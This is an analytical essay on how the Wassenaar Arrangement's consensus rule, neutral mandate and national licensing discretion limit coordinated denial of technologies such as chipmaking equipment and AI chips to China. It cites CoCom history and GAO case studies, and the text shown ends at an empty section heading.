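# Design features that limit the Wassenaar Arrangement as a tool of technology denial

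## What the Wassenaar Arrangement does and what technology denial requires

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an export control forum of 42 states. Its members, known as participating states, keep common lists of conventional arms and of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Each member requires its companies to obtain a licence to export anything on those lists. The forum began work in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies had restricted trade with communist states since 1950.

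CoCom practised technology denial, in which several suppliers work together to keep named countries from getting a technology for civil as well as military use. All 17 of its members helped found Wassenaar, but Russia also took part and the purpose was different. Since 2024 several of them have placed controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them without waiting for Wassenaar's lists to change. How far Wassenaar's rules limit denial depends on its short founding document, the Initial Elements, and on what denial requires of a group of suppliers.

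### Export licences and control lists

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. A control list sets out which items need one. A company compares its product with the technical thresholds on the list. If the product meets them, the company applies to a national authority and describes the goods, the buyer and the intended use. The secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement, in its chapter of a World Trade Organization handbook on export rules, says governments may consider the destination, regional security, the sensitivity of the item, the end user's credentials and the stated end use when deciding whether to approve the export.

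When an item is on a control list, a government must decide whether to license its export, but it doesn't have to refuse. A government that approved every application would still be "controlling" the item in Wassenaar's sense. A product just below the control threshold usually needs no licence, unless the exporting country has a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods depending on who will use them or for what.

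Wassenaar keeps two lists. The Munitions List has 22 categories of equipment specially designed for military use. The List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies has more than 1,000 items in nine categories, including electronics (category 3) and computers (category 4). Within a category, letters separate finished equipment from production and test equipment, materials, software and technology, so a chipmaking machine belongs under 3.B. The United States and the European Union reuse this numbering in their own lists, where Wassenaar's entry 5.A.2, on information security, becomes 5A002.

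### A political arrangement and its members

Wassenaar is a political agreement, not a treaty. Its members adopted the Initial Elements in July 1996 and have amended them since, and the secretariat describes their decisions as "politically binding". *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, calls the regime a voluntary association with no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. The rules that bind exporters are in national or EU law, and governments write the common lists into that law at their own pace. The European Commission brought the EU list into line with the 2025 decisions of Wassenaar and two other regimes only in September 2026.

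The organisation is small. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, representatives of all members meet as the Plenary, normally once a year in December, under a chair that rotates annually. A General Working Group deals with policy and an Experts Group with the control lists, while licensing and enforcement officers meet separately once a year. A small secretariat in Vienna supports them. The members keep their deliberations confidential, and outsiders learn the results mainly from the revised lists and a short statement by the chair.

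Thirty-three states founded the Arrangement and nine have joined since, most recently India, which the Plenary admitted in December 2017. Members include the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, home to the leading makers of chipmaking machines, as well as South Korea and Russia. China is not a member, nor is Taiwan, where the most important contract manufacturer of advanced chips is based, nor are Singapore and Malaysia, through which much of the electronics trade passes.

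Some countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement have adopted similar controls. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counts Taiwan, Singapore and Israel among them. Adopting a control list is only part of preventing diversion, however. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, put Singapore and Malaysia among five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and required licences for advanced chips sent there, with an exemption for companies with American headquarters or parents.

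A state that wants to join must produce or export arms or industrial equipment, use the Wassenaar lists as a reference, follow the main non-proliferation agreements and run effective export controls. It also needs the consent of every existing member.

### One firm commitment and three list tiers

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) reproduce the Initial Elements with their footnotes and amendments. The only firm commitment on exports themselves is in paragraph III.1, under which participating states "will control all items set forth in the Lists", with the aim of preventing unauthorised transfers. The other firm duties concern reporting, and much of the rest is about discussing risks and comparing practice.

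According to a footnote to this commitment, Russia and Ukraine regard the list as a reference list to help select dual-use goods that could contribute to making or improving conventional munitions. The footnote also named France until 2009, when France asked to have its name removed. The footnote does not release Russia or Ukraine from paragraph III.1, but it suggests that governments accepted the same commitment with somewhat different views of how strictly it bound them.

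The dual-use side has three tiers:

- The Dual-Use List is the full list. Items that appear only here, and on neither of the stricter lists, are basic items.
- The Sensitive List is an annex of items that call for closer attention.
- The Very Sensitive List is a further annex, for which members promise "extreme vigilance", each applying its own national conditions and criteria.

Until 2003 the members referred to the Basic, Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists as Tier 1, Tier 2 and a subset of Tier 2, and older writing uses those names. Members must require a licence for items in every tier. The tier mostly determines how much a government has to tell the other members afterwards. Members report refusals one by one only for items on the Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists.

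### Consensus and the two meanings of "veto"

Writers on export controls use "veto" for two different powers, and accounts of Wassenaar often conflate them. An export veto, which CoCom's members had, lets one member block another member's individual export. A list veto lets one member block a change to the common lists. Wassenaar's members have only a list veto, which follows from paragraph VII.5 of the Initial Elements: "All decisions in the framework of this Arrangement will be reached by consensus".

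Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block an addition to the common control lists. Some reference works get this wrong. NTI's page, for example, gives "the absence of a veto of revisions of these lists" as a difference between Wassenaar and CoCom. Yet the same page describes Wassenaar's decisions as consensual, and its entry for 2024 records that states acted nationally on quantum computing after the members failed to reach consensus. The mistake probably comes from the freedom members have in applying the lists, since each government decides for itself whether to license a listed machine.

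The Wassenaar Arrangement has made decisions by consensus from the start. The founders could not settle every issue at their first plenary in April 1996, so they suspended the meeting and finished in July. Members can also reach consensus without meeting. In 2004 they made a small amendment through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by the deadline.

Any member can veto the removal of an item from the common list as well as its addition. If a member blocks an addition, any government may still control that item under its own law, but it has no assurance that all 42 members will do the same.

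Russia has used its veto frequently since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Scowcroft's issue brief *Export Controls Beyond Security*. The Stockholm institute SIPRI reports that several proposed additions to the control lists failed because of a Russian veto, and that a growing number of states and the EU responded by adopting their own controls. The other members cannot easily remove Russia because, as CSIS points out, the Arrangement has no expulsion procedure and creating one would require Russia's agreement.

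Members have continued to update the control lists in less contested areas. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that the December 2025 Plenary updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they now consider to have no military significance. The statement's examples do not include chips or chipmaking tools.

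They do appear in the EU's update of September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes new entries for equipment that inspects extreme ultraviolet masks (the patterned plates used to print the finest chip features), wafer-cleaning machines and some advanced computing chips. The Commission said the update combined the regimes' 2025 decisions with "additional commitments" that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. Together with the chair's statement, this wording suggests that most of the chip entries came from commitments among some members rather than a decision by all 42.

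South Korea took over the chair for 2026. The members scheduled the next Plenary for December 2026 in Vienna, which also marks the Wassenaar Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. No outcome was public as of 5 December 2026. In late November, the Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still showed the lists agreed in December 2025.

### What a group of suppliers must do to deny a technology

Suppose companies in three countries make the same machine, and their governments want to keep it out of a fourth. The governments have to agree on the target, because a supplier that sees the fourth country as an ordinary customer will keep selling to it. They have to agree on the goods, because the buyer will order any model that one of them leaves off its control list. They also have to decide licence applications alike, even though these arrive one at a time, with different buyers and stated uses.

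When one of the three governments refuses a sale, something has to stop the others from undercutting it by approving an essentially identical one. The governments also have to detect diversion, because a trading company in a fifth country can lawfully buy the machine and ship it on.

Technology denial is harder when more than one country makes the product. A country that is the only maker of a machine can choose the target, write the control list and decide licence applications alone, and no other supplier can undercut it, but it still has to find out where its machines end up. When several countries make the machine, all five tasks require cooperation, and a maker outside the group can undo the group's work by selling to the target.

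Measured against these tasks, the Initial Elements provide the following.

| What denial requires | What Wassenaar provides | Does it do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a target | No named target, though members may cooperate over a state whose behaviour causes serious concern | No |
| Agree on the goods | Common lists, which members change by consensus | Yes, within the limits of the list veto |
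| Decide cases alike | Shared guidelines, with every decision left to the individual state | No |
| Stop members from selling what others refuse | A notice to the other members after the sale has been approved, for items on the two stricter lists | No |
| Detect diversion | Exchange of information about buyers, routes and risks | In part |

The one task Wassenaar performs well is agreeing on which goods to control, and countries outside it benefit too. Molnár (2026), the head of the secretariat, told a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty in *General Debate Statement* that the lists are "a public good" that any country may use, and that the Arrangement holds regular outreach discussions with 45 partner countries. A coalition that wanted to deny a technology could take its technical definitions from Wassenaar and settle everything else in a more private forum. It would have to write its own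 definitions for the newest goods, which Russia has an interest in keeping off the lists.

It is harder to judge how well the Arrangement prevents diversion. Paragraph I.1 of its Initial Elements includes this among its purposes, and an appendix suggests information that members might share about the companies buying goods, the routes and networks they use, sensitive end users, and ongoing diversion. This information would be useful to enforcement officers. But members share it voluntarily, the appendix covers only states outside the Arrangement, and the Initial Elements provide for no inspections or common checks on end users. Russia is also a member. The issue brief by Scowcroft mentions reports that Moscow has used the regime's information-sharing to collect intelligence, and a government that believed them would hesitate to tell all 41 other members how it had traced a smuggling route.

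## A mandate that names no target

Suppliers can jointly deny a country a technology only if they agree on which country to deny. CoCom's members kept a list of proscribed destinations, but Wassenaar's founders wrote no such list. In section I of the Initial Elements, which covers the Arrangement's purposes, they promised not to direct it against anyone. The only change of substance to that section since 1996 came in December 2001, when the members added a paragraph on terrorism.

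### The purposes, clause by clause

In paragraph I.1, the members agree to promote transparency and "greater responsibility" in transfers of arms and dual-use items, "thus preventing destabilising accumulations". Each also agrees to try, through its own policies, to keep exports from building up military capabilities that undermine regional and international security. The founders were concerned with military harm. Under this paragraph, a country that grows rich on imported machines or overtakes its suppliers in a civil industry does no harm unless its armed forces benefit.

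The founders left "destabilising accumulations" undefined. In 1998 the members approved a non-binding paper of questions for governments to ask about a state that is acquiring weapons, which the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) reprints with later amendments. The questions cover the state's military doctrine, how its neighbours would see the build-up, and whether its weapons exceed its legitimate defence needs. They also include whether a purchase would give the state's forces a substantial advantage or could lead to reverse engineering, and whether there is a clear risk that the state would "assert by force a territorial claim". A government worried about Taiwan could decide that China should not have a machine that another government, after answering the same questions, would sell it. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington non-profit,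 the members have no consensus on what makes a transfer destabilising.

Under paragraph I.2, the Arrangement complements the regimes for weapons of mass destruction and focuses on arms and sensitive dual-use items "where the risks are judged greatest". In 2003 the members added paragraph IV.2, which refers to a commitment to "maximum restraint as a matter of national policy" in exports to such high-risk destinations, especially regions in conflict, but does not name any regions either.

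Paragraph I.3 comes closest to denial because it provides for closer cooperation to prevent a purchase, which goes well beyond showing restraint. It applies when events in a region, or a state's behaviour, give the members "cause for serious concern". But it covers only arms and those sensitive dual-use items that the buyer would put to military use, and the founders set out no procedure for deciding that a state's behaviour has become a serious concern. A formal finding would need consensus, so Russia could block one about itself or about China. However, the text does not stop a dozen members from reaching the same view among themselves and refusing the same orders.

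Paragraph I.4 limits the Arrangement's mandate with three pledges. The Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", "will not impede bona fide civil transactions", and will not interfere with a state's right to acquire legitimate means of self-defence under the UN Charter. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Transparency & Responsibility since 1996* page still lists the first pledge among the organisation's main features.

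### From proscribed destinations to "countries of concern"

CoCom's controls targeted named countries. The National Academies' *Glossary*, part of a 1987 study of American export controls, lists 18 proscribed countries, among them the Soviet Union and its European allies, China, Vietnam, North Korea and Cuba. Under the "general embargo" it describes, members did not ship certain items to these countries unless every member approved an exception. A CIA paper describes CoCom as a "gentleman's agreement" without a treaty or charter, so its members named targets on a legal footing no firmer than Wassenaar's.

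Naming the target countries also let governments base controls on what those countries lacked. The National Academies glossary's definition of strategic items includes those in which proscribed nations had a deficiency that held back their arms production and that they were unlikely to overcome within a reasonable period. A regime without a target cannot easily use this test, because it requires assessing a particular country's deficiencies.

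CoCom could ease controls on a named target as well as tighten them. In *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, Ford (2022) writes that CoCom gave China its own category from 1980. It relaxed its rules again in 1983, as tension between Washington and Moscow rose, and treated China as a "friendly, nonaligned country". Ford was the US assistant secretary of state for international security and nonproliferation until shortly before writing the article.

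Some Americans wanted Wassenaar to continue this practice. Before it was founded, *Proliferation*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, urged the United States to insist on listing Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as proscribed destinations. The Clinton administration also wanted to target these countries. Grimmett's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006), a report for the US Congress, records that most other negotiating countries preferred a general objective of promoting security and stability, with each member choosing its own targets.

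*The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson 1999), a political scientist's history of the negotiations, reports that France and Germany resisted naming Iran and Iraq as targets at the first plenary in April 1996. That December, European delegations at first objected even to a closing statement that mentioned Afghanistan only as a conflict area to which no member was exporting arms.

The United States obtained outside the Arrangement's text some of what it could not get included. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, a speech given in Washington in January 1996, Davis (1996), then US under secretary of state for arms control, said that every participating country had a national policy against transferring arms, or sensitive technologies for military purposes, to the four "pariah countries". The United States had insisted on this and would demand the same of new members. It had held up Russia's entry until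 June 1995, when, according to Grimmett, Russia agreed not to make new weapons contracts with Iran.

On this reading, "a cause for serious concern" politely referred to four governments. The Americans expected to add others. At a press conference after the December 1996 plenary, which a disarmament journal published as *Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Meeting*, Davis called Sudan another cause for concern and said the US delegation had encouraged other members to stop trading arms with it.

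Other members partly shared the American reading. At a hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, published as *The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls* (2000), John Holum, the State Department's senior adviser on arms control, testified that no country was an explicit target but that there was "broad agreement" on the four. Senator Joseph Lieberman said at the same hearing that American perceptions of China, Iraq and Iran differed fundamentally from those of the allies.

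Both could be right, because Holum was describing a policy on arms and on sensitive items for military end use, not on civil trade. Davis conceded that the United States still had "serious concerns" about European high-technology sales to Iran. It had obtained only a growing recognition that some of this trade, even for civilian use, should not be secret. If the allies could not agree to stop civil technology sales to Iran, which was a small market and a pariah in Washington's view, they were unlikely to agree to stop sales to a large market such as China.

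### Does neutrality prevent denial?

Ford makes the fullest case that Wassenaar's neutrality has left it unfit for the present. He argues that its founders assumed competition between great powers had ended and designed the regime to keep advanced weapons technology from a few "rogue" states on the margins. Its members cannot formally name even those states, he points out, let alone apply stricter controls to Russia and China. As an argument that neutrality prevents technology denial, the case needs four premises:

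1. Suppliers cannot deny a technology without agreeing on a target.
2. The pledge in paragraph I.4 stops Wassenaar's members from agreeing on one.
3. A control list that applies to every destination cannot shut out a single country.
4. Denying a general-purpose technology means refusing civil buyers, which the members have promised not to do.

When several suppliers make a product, they need to agree on a target but don't have to name it in a founding document, as the policies on the four states in the 1990s show. An unwritten understanding covers only what the governments already agree on, and when European companies sold civil technology to Iran, the United States had no common text to hold their governments to.

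The pledge of neutrality is less of an obstacle to agreement than its wording suggests. It concerns how the members use the Arrangement, not what each of the 42 governments may do, and the paragraph before it provides for cooperation over a state whose behaviour causes serious concern. Together, the two paragraphs allow members to treat a state as a temporary enemy but not a permanent one. Deleting the pledge would also change little today, because the members would still need consensus to name a country. Russia would be unlikely to consent to naming China and would certainly not consent to naming itself. On this point, Ford's complaint is really about the consensus rule, which he also criticises.

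A neutral list can still shut out one country, since each government can license a listed item for one destination and refuse it for another. The United States has long used the lists in this way. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) describes anti-terrorism controls that the bureau applied to items on the multilateral lists, aimed at seven countries the secretary of state had designated as supporters of terrorism. The Netherlands and Japan named no country in their 2023 rules on chipmaking tools and left licensing officers to distinguish between destinations.

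Naming no target has a diplomatic advantage, since the exporting government never has to announce an embargo. But officials in several capitals must separately reach the same decision on each order. Ford would rather control exports by destination, which would bring back something like CoCom's default refusal. Supplier governments would then avoid many disputes about individual buyers, but they would first have to agree on whether to restrict the country as a whole.

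The premise about civil buyers is the strongest of the four. Companies buy most of the world's advanced chips and nearly all the machines that make them, so keeping frontier computing from a country mainly means refusing sales to companies. Such a refusal does not breach paragraph I.4. Each member alone decides on its sales, and no one enforces the pledge. But a government that refuses a civil order cannot easily cite Wassenaar's purposes when it asks other suppliers to refuse too, and any that prefer to sell can cite the pledge in reply.

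Much then depends on the words "bona fide", which the founders did not define. A purchase is hardly in good faith if the buyer is concealing a military customer. Because China's strategy of military-civil fusion seeks to let technology pass freely between the civil economy and the armed forces, Ford concludes that suppliers should worry less about who the buyer is and more about which country it is in. If other members fully accepted this, no advanced sale to China would count as civil and the pledge would have no effect there.

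They have some reason not to, because Ford himself says that fusion "aspires" to make the distinction between civil and military users irrelevant, and an aspiration is weak evidence about a particular company. It is better evidence that a buyer's assurances may not hold, since a state with this strategy has an interest in overriding them.

### A commercial factory orders a lithography machine

Suppose a factory in China that makes processors for phones and cars orders an immersion lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon by shining light through a thin layer of water. No government has found that the factory has any military customers. The machine's manufacturer asks its own government for permission to ship it.

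If the machine is on the Dual-Use List, it needs a licence even if the buyer is civilian. If it falls just below the threshold, the members' common catch-all control is unlikely to apply. In a 2003 statement reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's compendium, members agreed to require licences for unlisted items bound for a destination under an arms embargo when the authorities tell the exporter that the items may be for a military end use. The statement's guiding definition of military end use is use in conjunction with an item on the national military list. China is under no UN arms embargo, although the EU has maintained its own since 1989. Processors for phones would not meet the definition in any case. The same statement reserves each member's right to restrict exports "for other reasons of public policy", so the government could control the machine on its own authority.

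If the machine is listed, paragraph I.3 gives the licensing officer little help, because there is no sign of a military end use. Paragraph I.1 is broader and covers exports that contribute to the "development or enhancement" of harmful military capabilities. The officer could argue that the machine adds to China's capacity to make chips, that some of the chips will end up in weapons, and that no supplier can keep the capacity civil once it exists. Each step is plausible, but much the same argument applies to a steel mill or a power station, and the members plainly did not mean to stop trade in those. Paragraph I.4 favours approval, but paragraph II.3 still lets the government refuse.

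Two members could thus receive the same export order and apply the same text conscientiously, yet one could approve the export and the other refuse it. Each could defend its decision to the other members.

Under section V, the Wassenaar Arrangement's members report a refusal only where their reasons are "relevant to the purposes of the Arrangement". A refusal based on the risk that a factory will supply the army qualifies, but one meant to preserve a lead in chipmaking probably does not. A government that hopes others will follow it therefore has reason to put its case in military terms, even when its motives are wider.

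The case would be easy if the factory were selling processors to a company that builds missile guidance systems. Both I.1 and I.3 would support refusal, and another member would find it awkward to take the order. Wassenaar's purposes support denial when a supplier has evidence about the user. Governments that want to hold back a country's entire chip industry usually lack such evidence for most of its factories, and their policy does not depend on having it.

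### Whether AI capability counts as military

The Wassenaar Arrangement's compendium sets out the members' criteria for choosing dual-use items at three levels. An item belongs on the Dual-Use List if it is a "major or key" element for developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. For the Sensitive List, it must be a key element "directly related to" advanced conventional military capabilities, and for the Very Sensitive List, it must be "essential" for the most advanced ones. A footnote to the Dual-Use List criterion ties "military capabilities" to what the Munitions List controls.

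On a narrow reading, that footnote requires a link between the chip and some piece of military equipment. A processor that helps a drone recognise targets has such a link, as does a cluster that simulates missile designs. A data centre that trains a model for office work does not, although it may use the same chips. On a broader reading, the capacity to train powerful models is itself a key element in developing and enhancing weapons, because a military can use such models for design, planning and intelligence.

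The broader reading has a precedent. As the Cold War was ending, the Heritage Foundation described CoCom's standard of "strategic significance", which covered technologies that make an adversary's armed forces more effective. Its example was supercomputers, which few people would have called weapons. Wassenaar's list has a category for computers, so its members already accept that general computing power above some threshold can matter militarily.

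AI chips can therefore qualify for the Dual-Use List under an ordinary reading of the criteria, which concern what an item can do, not what a given buyer intends. Adding them to the Sensitive List would be harder. A general-purpose processor is not obviously "directly related" to a weapon, and under a note to the criteria, "General commercially applied materials or components should not be included". Another note allows exceptions in "special circumstances". The choice of list matters because paragraph I.3 provides for preventing acquisition only for sensitive dual-use items.

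The criteria also include whether the item is available from outside the membership, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. Engineers can measure a chip's processing speed, but they would have far more trouble writing a threshold for how useful an AI model is to an army.

Even after the members list an item, a government that wants to refuse a licence on grounds the others recognise must connect the sale to military capabilities that undermine security. It can make that connection for a country's military use of AI, but not if the aim is to slow the country's AI industry in general, including its uses in medicine, commerce and science. A policy of technology denial slows the whole industry whether or not the government intends it to.

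### The case for neutrality

Wassenaar would have had fewer members if it had named its targets. Lipson writes that European governments thought the new regime needed Russia to be effective or legitimate, and refused to start without it. William Reinsch, who then ran US export administration, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the broad membership was one of the Arrangement's successes. He pointed to Russia, Ukraine and former Warsaw Pact states, to Austria, Sweden and Switzerland, which had stayed outside NATO, and to newer industrial powers such as South Korea and Argentina. Several of these countries would have hesitated to join an openly anti-Russian or anti-Chinese body, and each makes goods that buyers could have ordered without a common licence requirement if it had stayed out.

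Neutrality even helped with denial in one case. Russia wanted to join a forum that was not aimed at it, and gave up new arms contracts with Iran to do so. Washington could not have struck that bargain through a CoCom successor that still targeted Russia.

A list of targets also goes out of date. Holum reminded the senators that CoCom's former targets were by then members of Wassenaar, trading partners and in some cases treaty allies. Unlike a list of countries, a rule about behaviour can outlast a change of government, but it leaves members to argue over whose behaviour is bad enough.

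Neutral wording also gives governments some protection under trade law. World trade rules generally forbid restrictions on exports and discrimination between trading partners, with an exception for essential security interests. The secretariat's chapter in the WTO handbook mentions the pledge on civil transactions alongside members' other international obligations, and maintains that national controls under Wassenaar are consistent with those obligations. A government that requires a licence for a listed machine can present the requirement as a shared security measure that applies to every destination. This protection is weaker if the government then refuses every applicant from one country, because it is no longer treating destinations equally. It would probably have to rely on the security exception.

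The value of the wide membership depends on whether members can keep the common lists current. CSIS reports that the Confederation of Finnish Industries blames the difficulty of adding items for a rise in "unilateral, non-harmonized decisions". The VDMA, which represents German and European machine builders, wants members to implement control proposals even when Russia vetoes them, and two Swedish industry associations want a separate EU regime. Governments could do either and still keep the lists neutral in form, since a smaller group can adopt a common entry for a machine without naming the country it is targeting.

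## National discretion over licences

Wassenaar's founders left each member free to make its own licensing decisions, so two governments that share a purpose can still judge the same order differently. Paragraph II.3 of the Initial Elements makes the decision to transfer or refuse any item "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Under the paragraph's second sentence, members also carry out everything else they do under the Arrangement according to national law and policy and "on the basis of national discretion".

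The phrase "national discretion" dates from the last months of CoCom. Grimmett recounts that CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to disband it and move to national discretion from January 1994. In the talks on a successor, no government appeared to want CoCom's strong controls back. National discretion with some coordination was the most rigorous procedure to emerge, and only the United States favoured notifying other members before a sale.

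### From a listed item to a licence

According to *Revising export control lists* (Evans 2014), an export control system assumes that governments can define the items to be controlled, know whom they want to keep them from, and can control them in practice. A list addresses the first assumption, while licensing and enforcement address the other two. Wassenaar's members share a control list, but each government handles its own licensing and enforcement.

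Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement must require a licence for listed goods, but they are not obliged to refuse one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a study of chipmaking equipment sales to China by the US Congress's investigative office, describes members as committing only to scrutinise such goods.

A member government can excuse exporters from applying for a licence at all. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), which compares Wassenaar with the three regimes on nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology, gives high-performance computers as an example. Wassenaar's control threshold was 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The United States had the same threshold but added a licence exception for faster machines. In January 2002 the president announced that the ceiling on this exception would rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS for countries such as China,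 India and Russia.

Under the new US ceiling of 190,000, an American company could ship a computer rated at 100,000 to China without an individual licence, while a member with no such exception would have to examine the sale. The United States wanted tighter multilateral controls more than any other member did, but its own system was looser for this item. Several members accused it of acting unilaterally. In September 2002 the members raised the common threshold to 190,000 as well.

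A government can also license many shipments at once. GAO's *Export Controls* (2010) compared six allies' systems with the American one, but did not assess which worked better. France and the United Kingdom let companies with a satisfactory compliance record send several shipments of less sensitive defence items under one licence, whereas American arms rules generally required a licence for each proposed export. Under its "validated end-user" programme, the United States allowed approved factories in China to receive controlled chipmaking equipment without individual licences. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) warned that problems with the programme might limit the government's ability to ensure that the factories used the equipment as intended.

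The Initial Elements do not prescribe a presumption of approval or denial for licence applications, so national policy sets it, and much depends on that choice. A presumption of denial puts the burden on the applicant, so an officer with little information about the buyer refuses. In 2002 American regulations presumed approval for China and allowed officials to approve even a sale to a military end user. Items that would contribute directly and significantly to fields such as electronic warfare, intelligence gathering and air superiority were exceptions, and could face longer review or refusal.

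Governments also differ in what they must show about an exporter's knowledge of the end use before they can act. GAO found that some countries' catch-all controls required the authorities to show that the exporter had absolute knowledge that the goods would support a weapons of mass destruction programme. American authorities needed to show only that the exporter knew or suspected this.

SIA (2022), the trade association of the American chip industry, told the US government that none of the partner countries it reviewed could create general end-use and end-user controls on unlisted items for reasons unrelated to proliferation. With some exceptions in South Korea and Taiwan, their controls on chip-specific items did not go beyond Wassenaar's list. SIA's members had a commercial interest in seeing foreign competitors face the same restrictions, but CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current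 Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025) also treats allied legal powers as a limit on American strategy. It describes the multilateral regimes as too inflexible and slow for the controls Washington wants, so those controls depend on what allies can do outside the regimes.

National law limits the discretion a government has under paragraph II.3. A government may want to refuse a sale but lack the legal power to do so, particularly if the item is not on the common list.

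### The reference-list footnote and the best-practice papers

The footnote in which Russia and Ukraine call the Dual-Use List a reference list has changed over time. An early text published by the Federation of American Scientists attributes the view to France and Russia. The secretariat's notes on later amendments do not record Ukraine being added, so Ukraine probably associated itself with the footnote when it joined the Arrangement in July 1996.

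If the list is only an aid to identifying goods useful for munitions, a listed chipmaking tool bound for a telephone factory might deserve little attention. This reading makes almost no difference at the licensing stage, because any member can already approve the sale under paragraph II.3. The footnote would matter more if a government relied on it to leave an item off its national list, which would conflict with the duty to control every listed item.

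Members have failed to adopt the control list even when no footnote qualified their duty to do so. Argentina was a founding member, but in 1999 it still had no export controls on dual-use items and had not adopted the Wassenaar list, according to GAO's study of the four regimes. The United States urged it to legislate, and its controls took effect in June 2000.

The members have tried to make their licensing more consistent through best-practice papers. By July 2014, paragraph II.7 of the Initial Elements listed 11 guidelines and other documents as a basis for decisions, to be applied through each member's "own national legislation and policies". Most concern arms. The Wassenaar Arrangement has also published guidelines on licensing basic and sensitive dual-use items and a paper on very sensitive ones, but the paragraph listed neither.

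The Wassenaar Arrangement's papers leave licensing decisions to national governments. The paper on destabilising accumulations sets no fixed order of priority among its questions and keeps licensing "under national control". The paper on enforcement is a non-binding compilation of different members' practices. It advises governments to confirm the stated end use before issuing a licence, by means ranging from document checks to visits to the premises. Two officers could therefore both follow this advice even if one accepted a signed certificate and the other insisted on an inspection.

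### How far licensing diverges

GAO concluded that the United States was the only Wassenaar member that considered China's purchases of chipmaking equipment a cause for concern. Imported technology had helped China narrow its gap with American chipmaking from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two or less. For its study, GAO interviewed more than 170 people in industry, universities and governments between February 2001 and January 2002, visited Chinese factories and examined data from Wassenaar's secretariat.

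The claim that no other member was concerned rests on fairly limited evidence. In Vienna, GAO met officials from the American, Russian and Japanese missions, three of the 33 at the time, and it relied on secondary sources for its account of foreign law. The licences governments were granting are better evidence. European, Japanese and American authorities had all approved tools at least two generations more advanced than the Wassenaar threshold, then 0.50 micron, a measure of the smallest features on a chip.

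The United States approved most applications too. From fiscal year 1997 to 2000, it approved 64.6% of licence applications for chipmaking equipment bound for China and 78.3% of those for materials. By value, it refused only 0.4% and 0.5% respectively, out of nearly $1.6 billion in applications. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile exactly because one counts licences and the other dollars, but neither indicates a policy of broad denial. GAO could not calculate comparable rates for other governments because it had no access to their licensing data.

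American policy was also unclear to the companies subject to it. Two senior officials told GAO that the United States had an undocumented practice of keeping China at least two generations behind the commercial state of the art. The departments of Commerce, Defense and State denied that this was policy, although Commerce acknowledged in its comments that it limited certain exports in this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, American companies throughout the chip supply chain could sell a range of products in China until 2018. The United States later changed its approach without needing to amend paragraph II.3.

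Members disagreed more visibly over particular buyers. In May 1998 the US Commerce Department refused to let Emcore, of New Jersey, sell a metal organic chemical vapour deposition machine to a semiconductor research institute in Hebei. Such machines can make compound semiconductors for missiles and satellites, and officials feared that the institute would divert the machine to military use. The institute bought a similar one from Aixtron in Germany. The US government protested formally to the German government, but the sale had gone through and Emcore had lost a contract worth millions of dollars.

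Three years later, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a new Shanghai chipmaker, ordered a machine for making mask patterns from ETEC in California. The American licence took so long that SMIC cancelled the order and bought from Micronic in Sweden. The US Commerce Department later approved the sale of a more advanced ETEC model to SMIC. No government had refused SMIC, but the order moved from one Wassenaar member to another because their licensing speeds differed.

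American toolmakers had named six such losses, but GAO could verify only these two. It also saw German deposition machines at a Beijing institute to which the United States had refused licences. There are too few cases to tell how often members reached opposite decisions, but they show that one member's refusal could achieve little when another approved the sale.

Counts of refusals are harder to interpret. GAO's study of the four regimes found that three countries accounted for 66% of the 951 refusals reported across them. Those countries may have been stricter, or they may have received more applications or reported more faithfully. Australia, France and Japan also discouraged companies from applying for licences their governments were likely to refuse, which kept some refusals out of the figures, so a country with few recorded refusals was not necessarily lenient.

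Even changes to the common list took effect at different times. The European Union adopted the changes of December 2000 within three months, while the United States took 15 months to adopt all of them.

Governments that now share much of Washington's concern still apply export controls inconsistently. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), an investigative report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes the countries in the chipmaking equipment supply chain as having "substantially varying abilities" to apply controls. According to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, the committee found that differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese firms that American companies could not supply. Chinese chipmakers lawfully bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading suppliers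 in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. That total includes sales that all three governments allowed, so it does not show how much business went to foreign toolmakers because of the differences.

### The machine for SMIC

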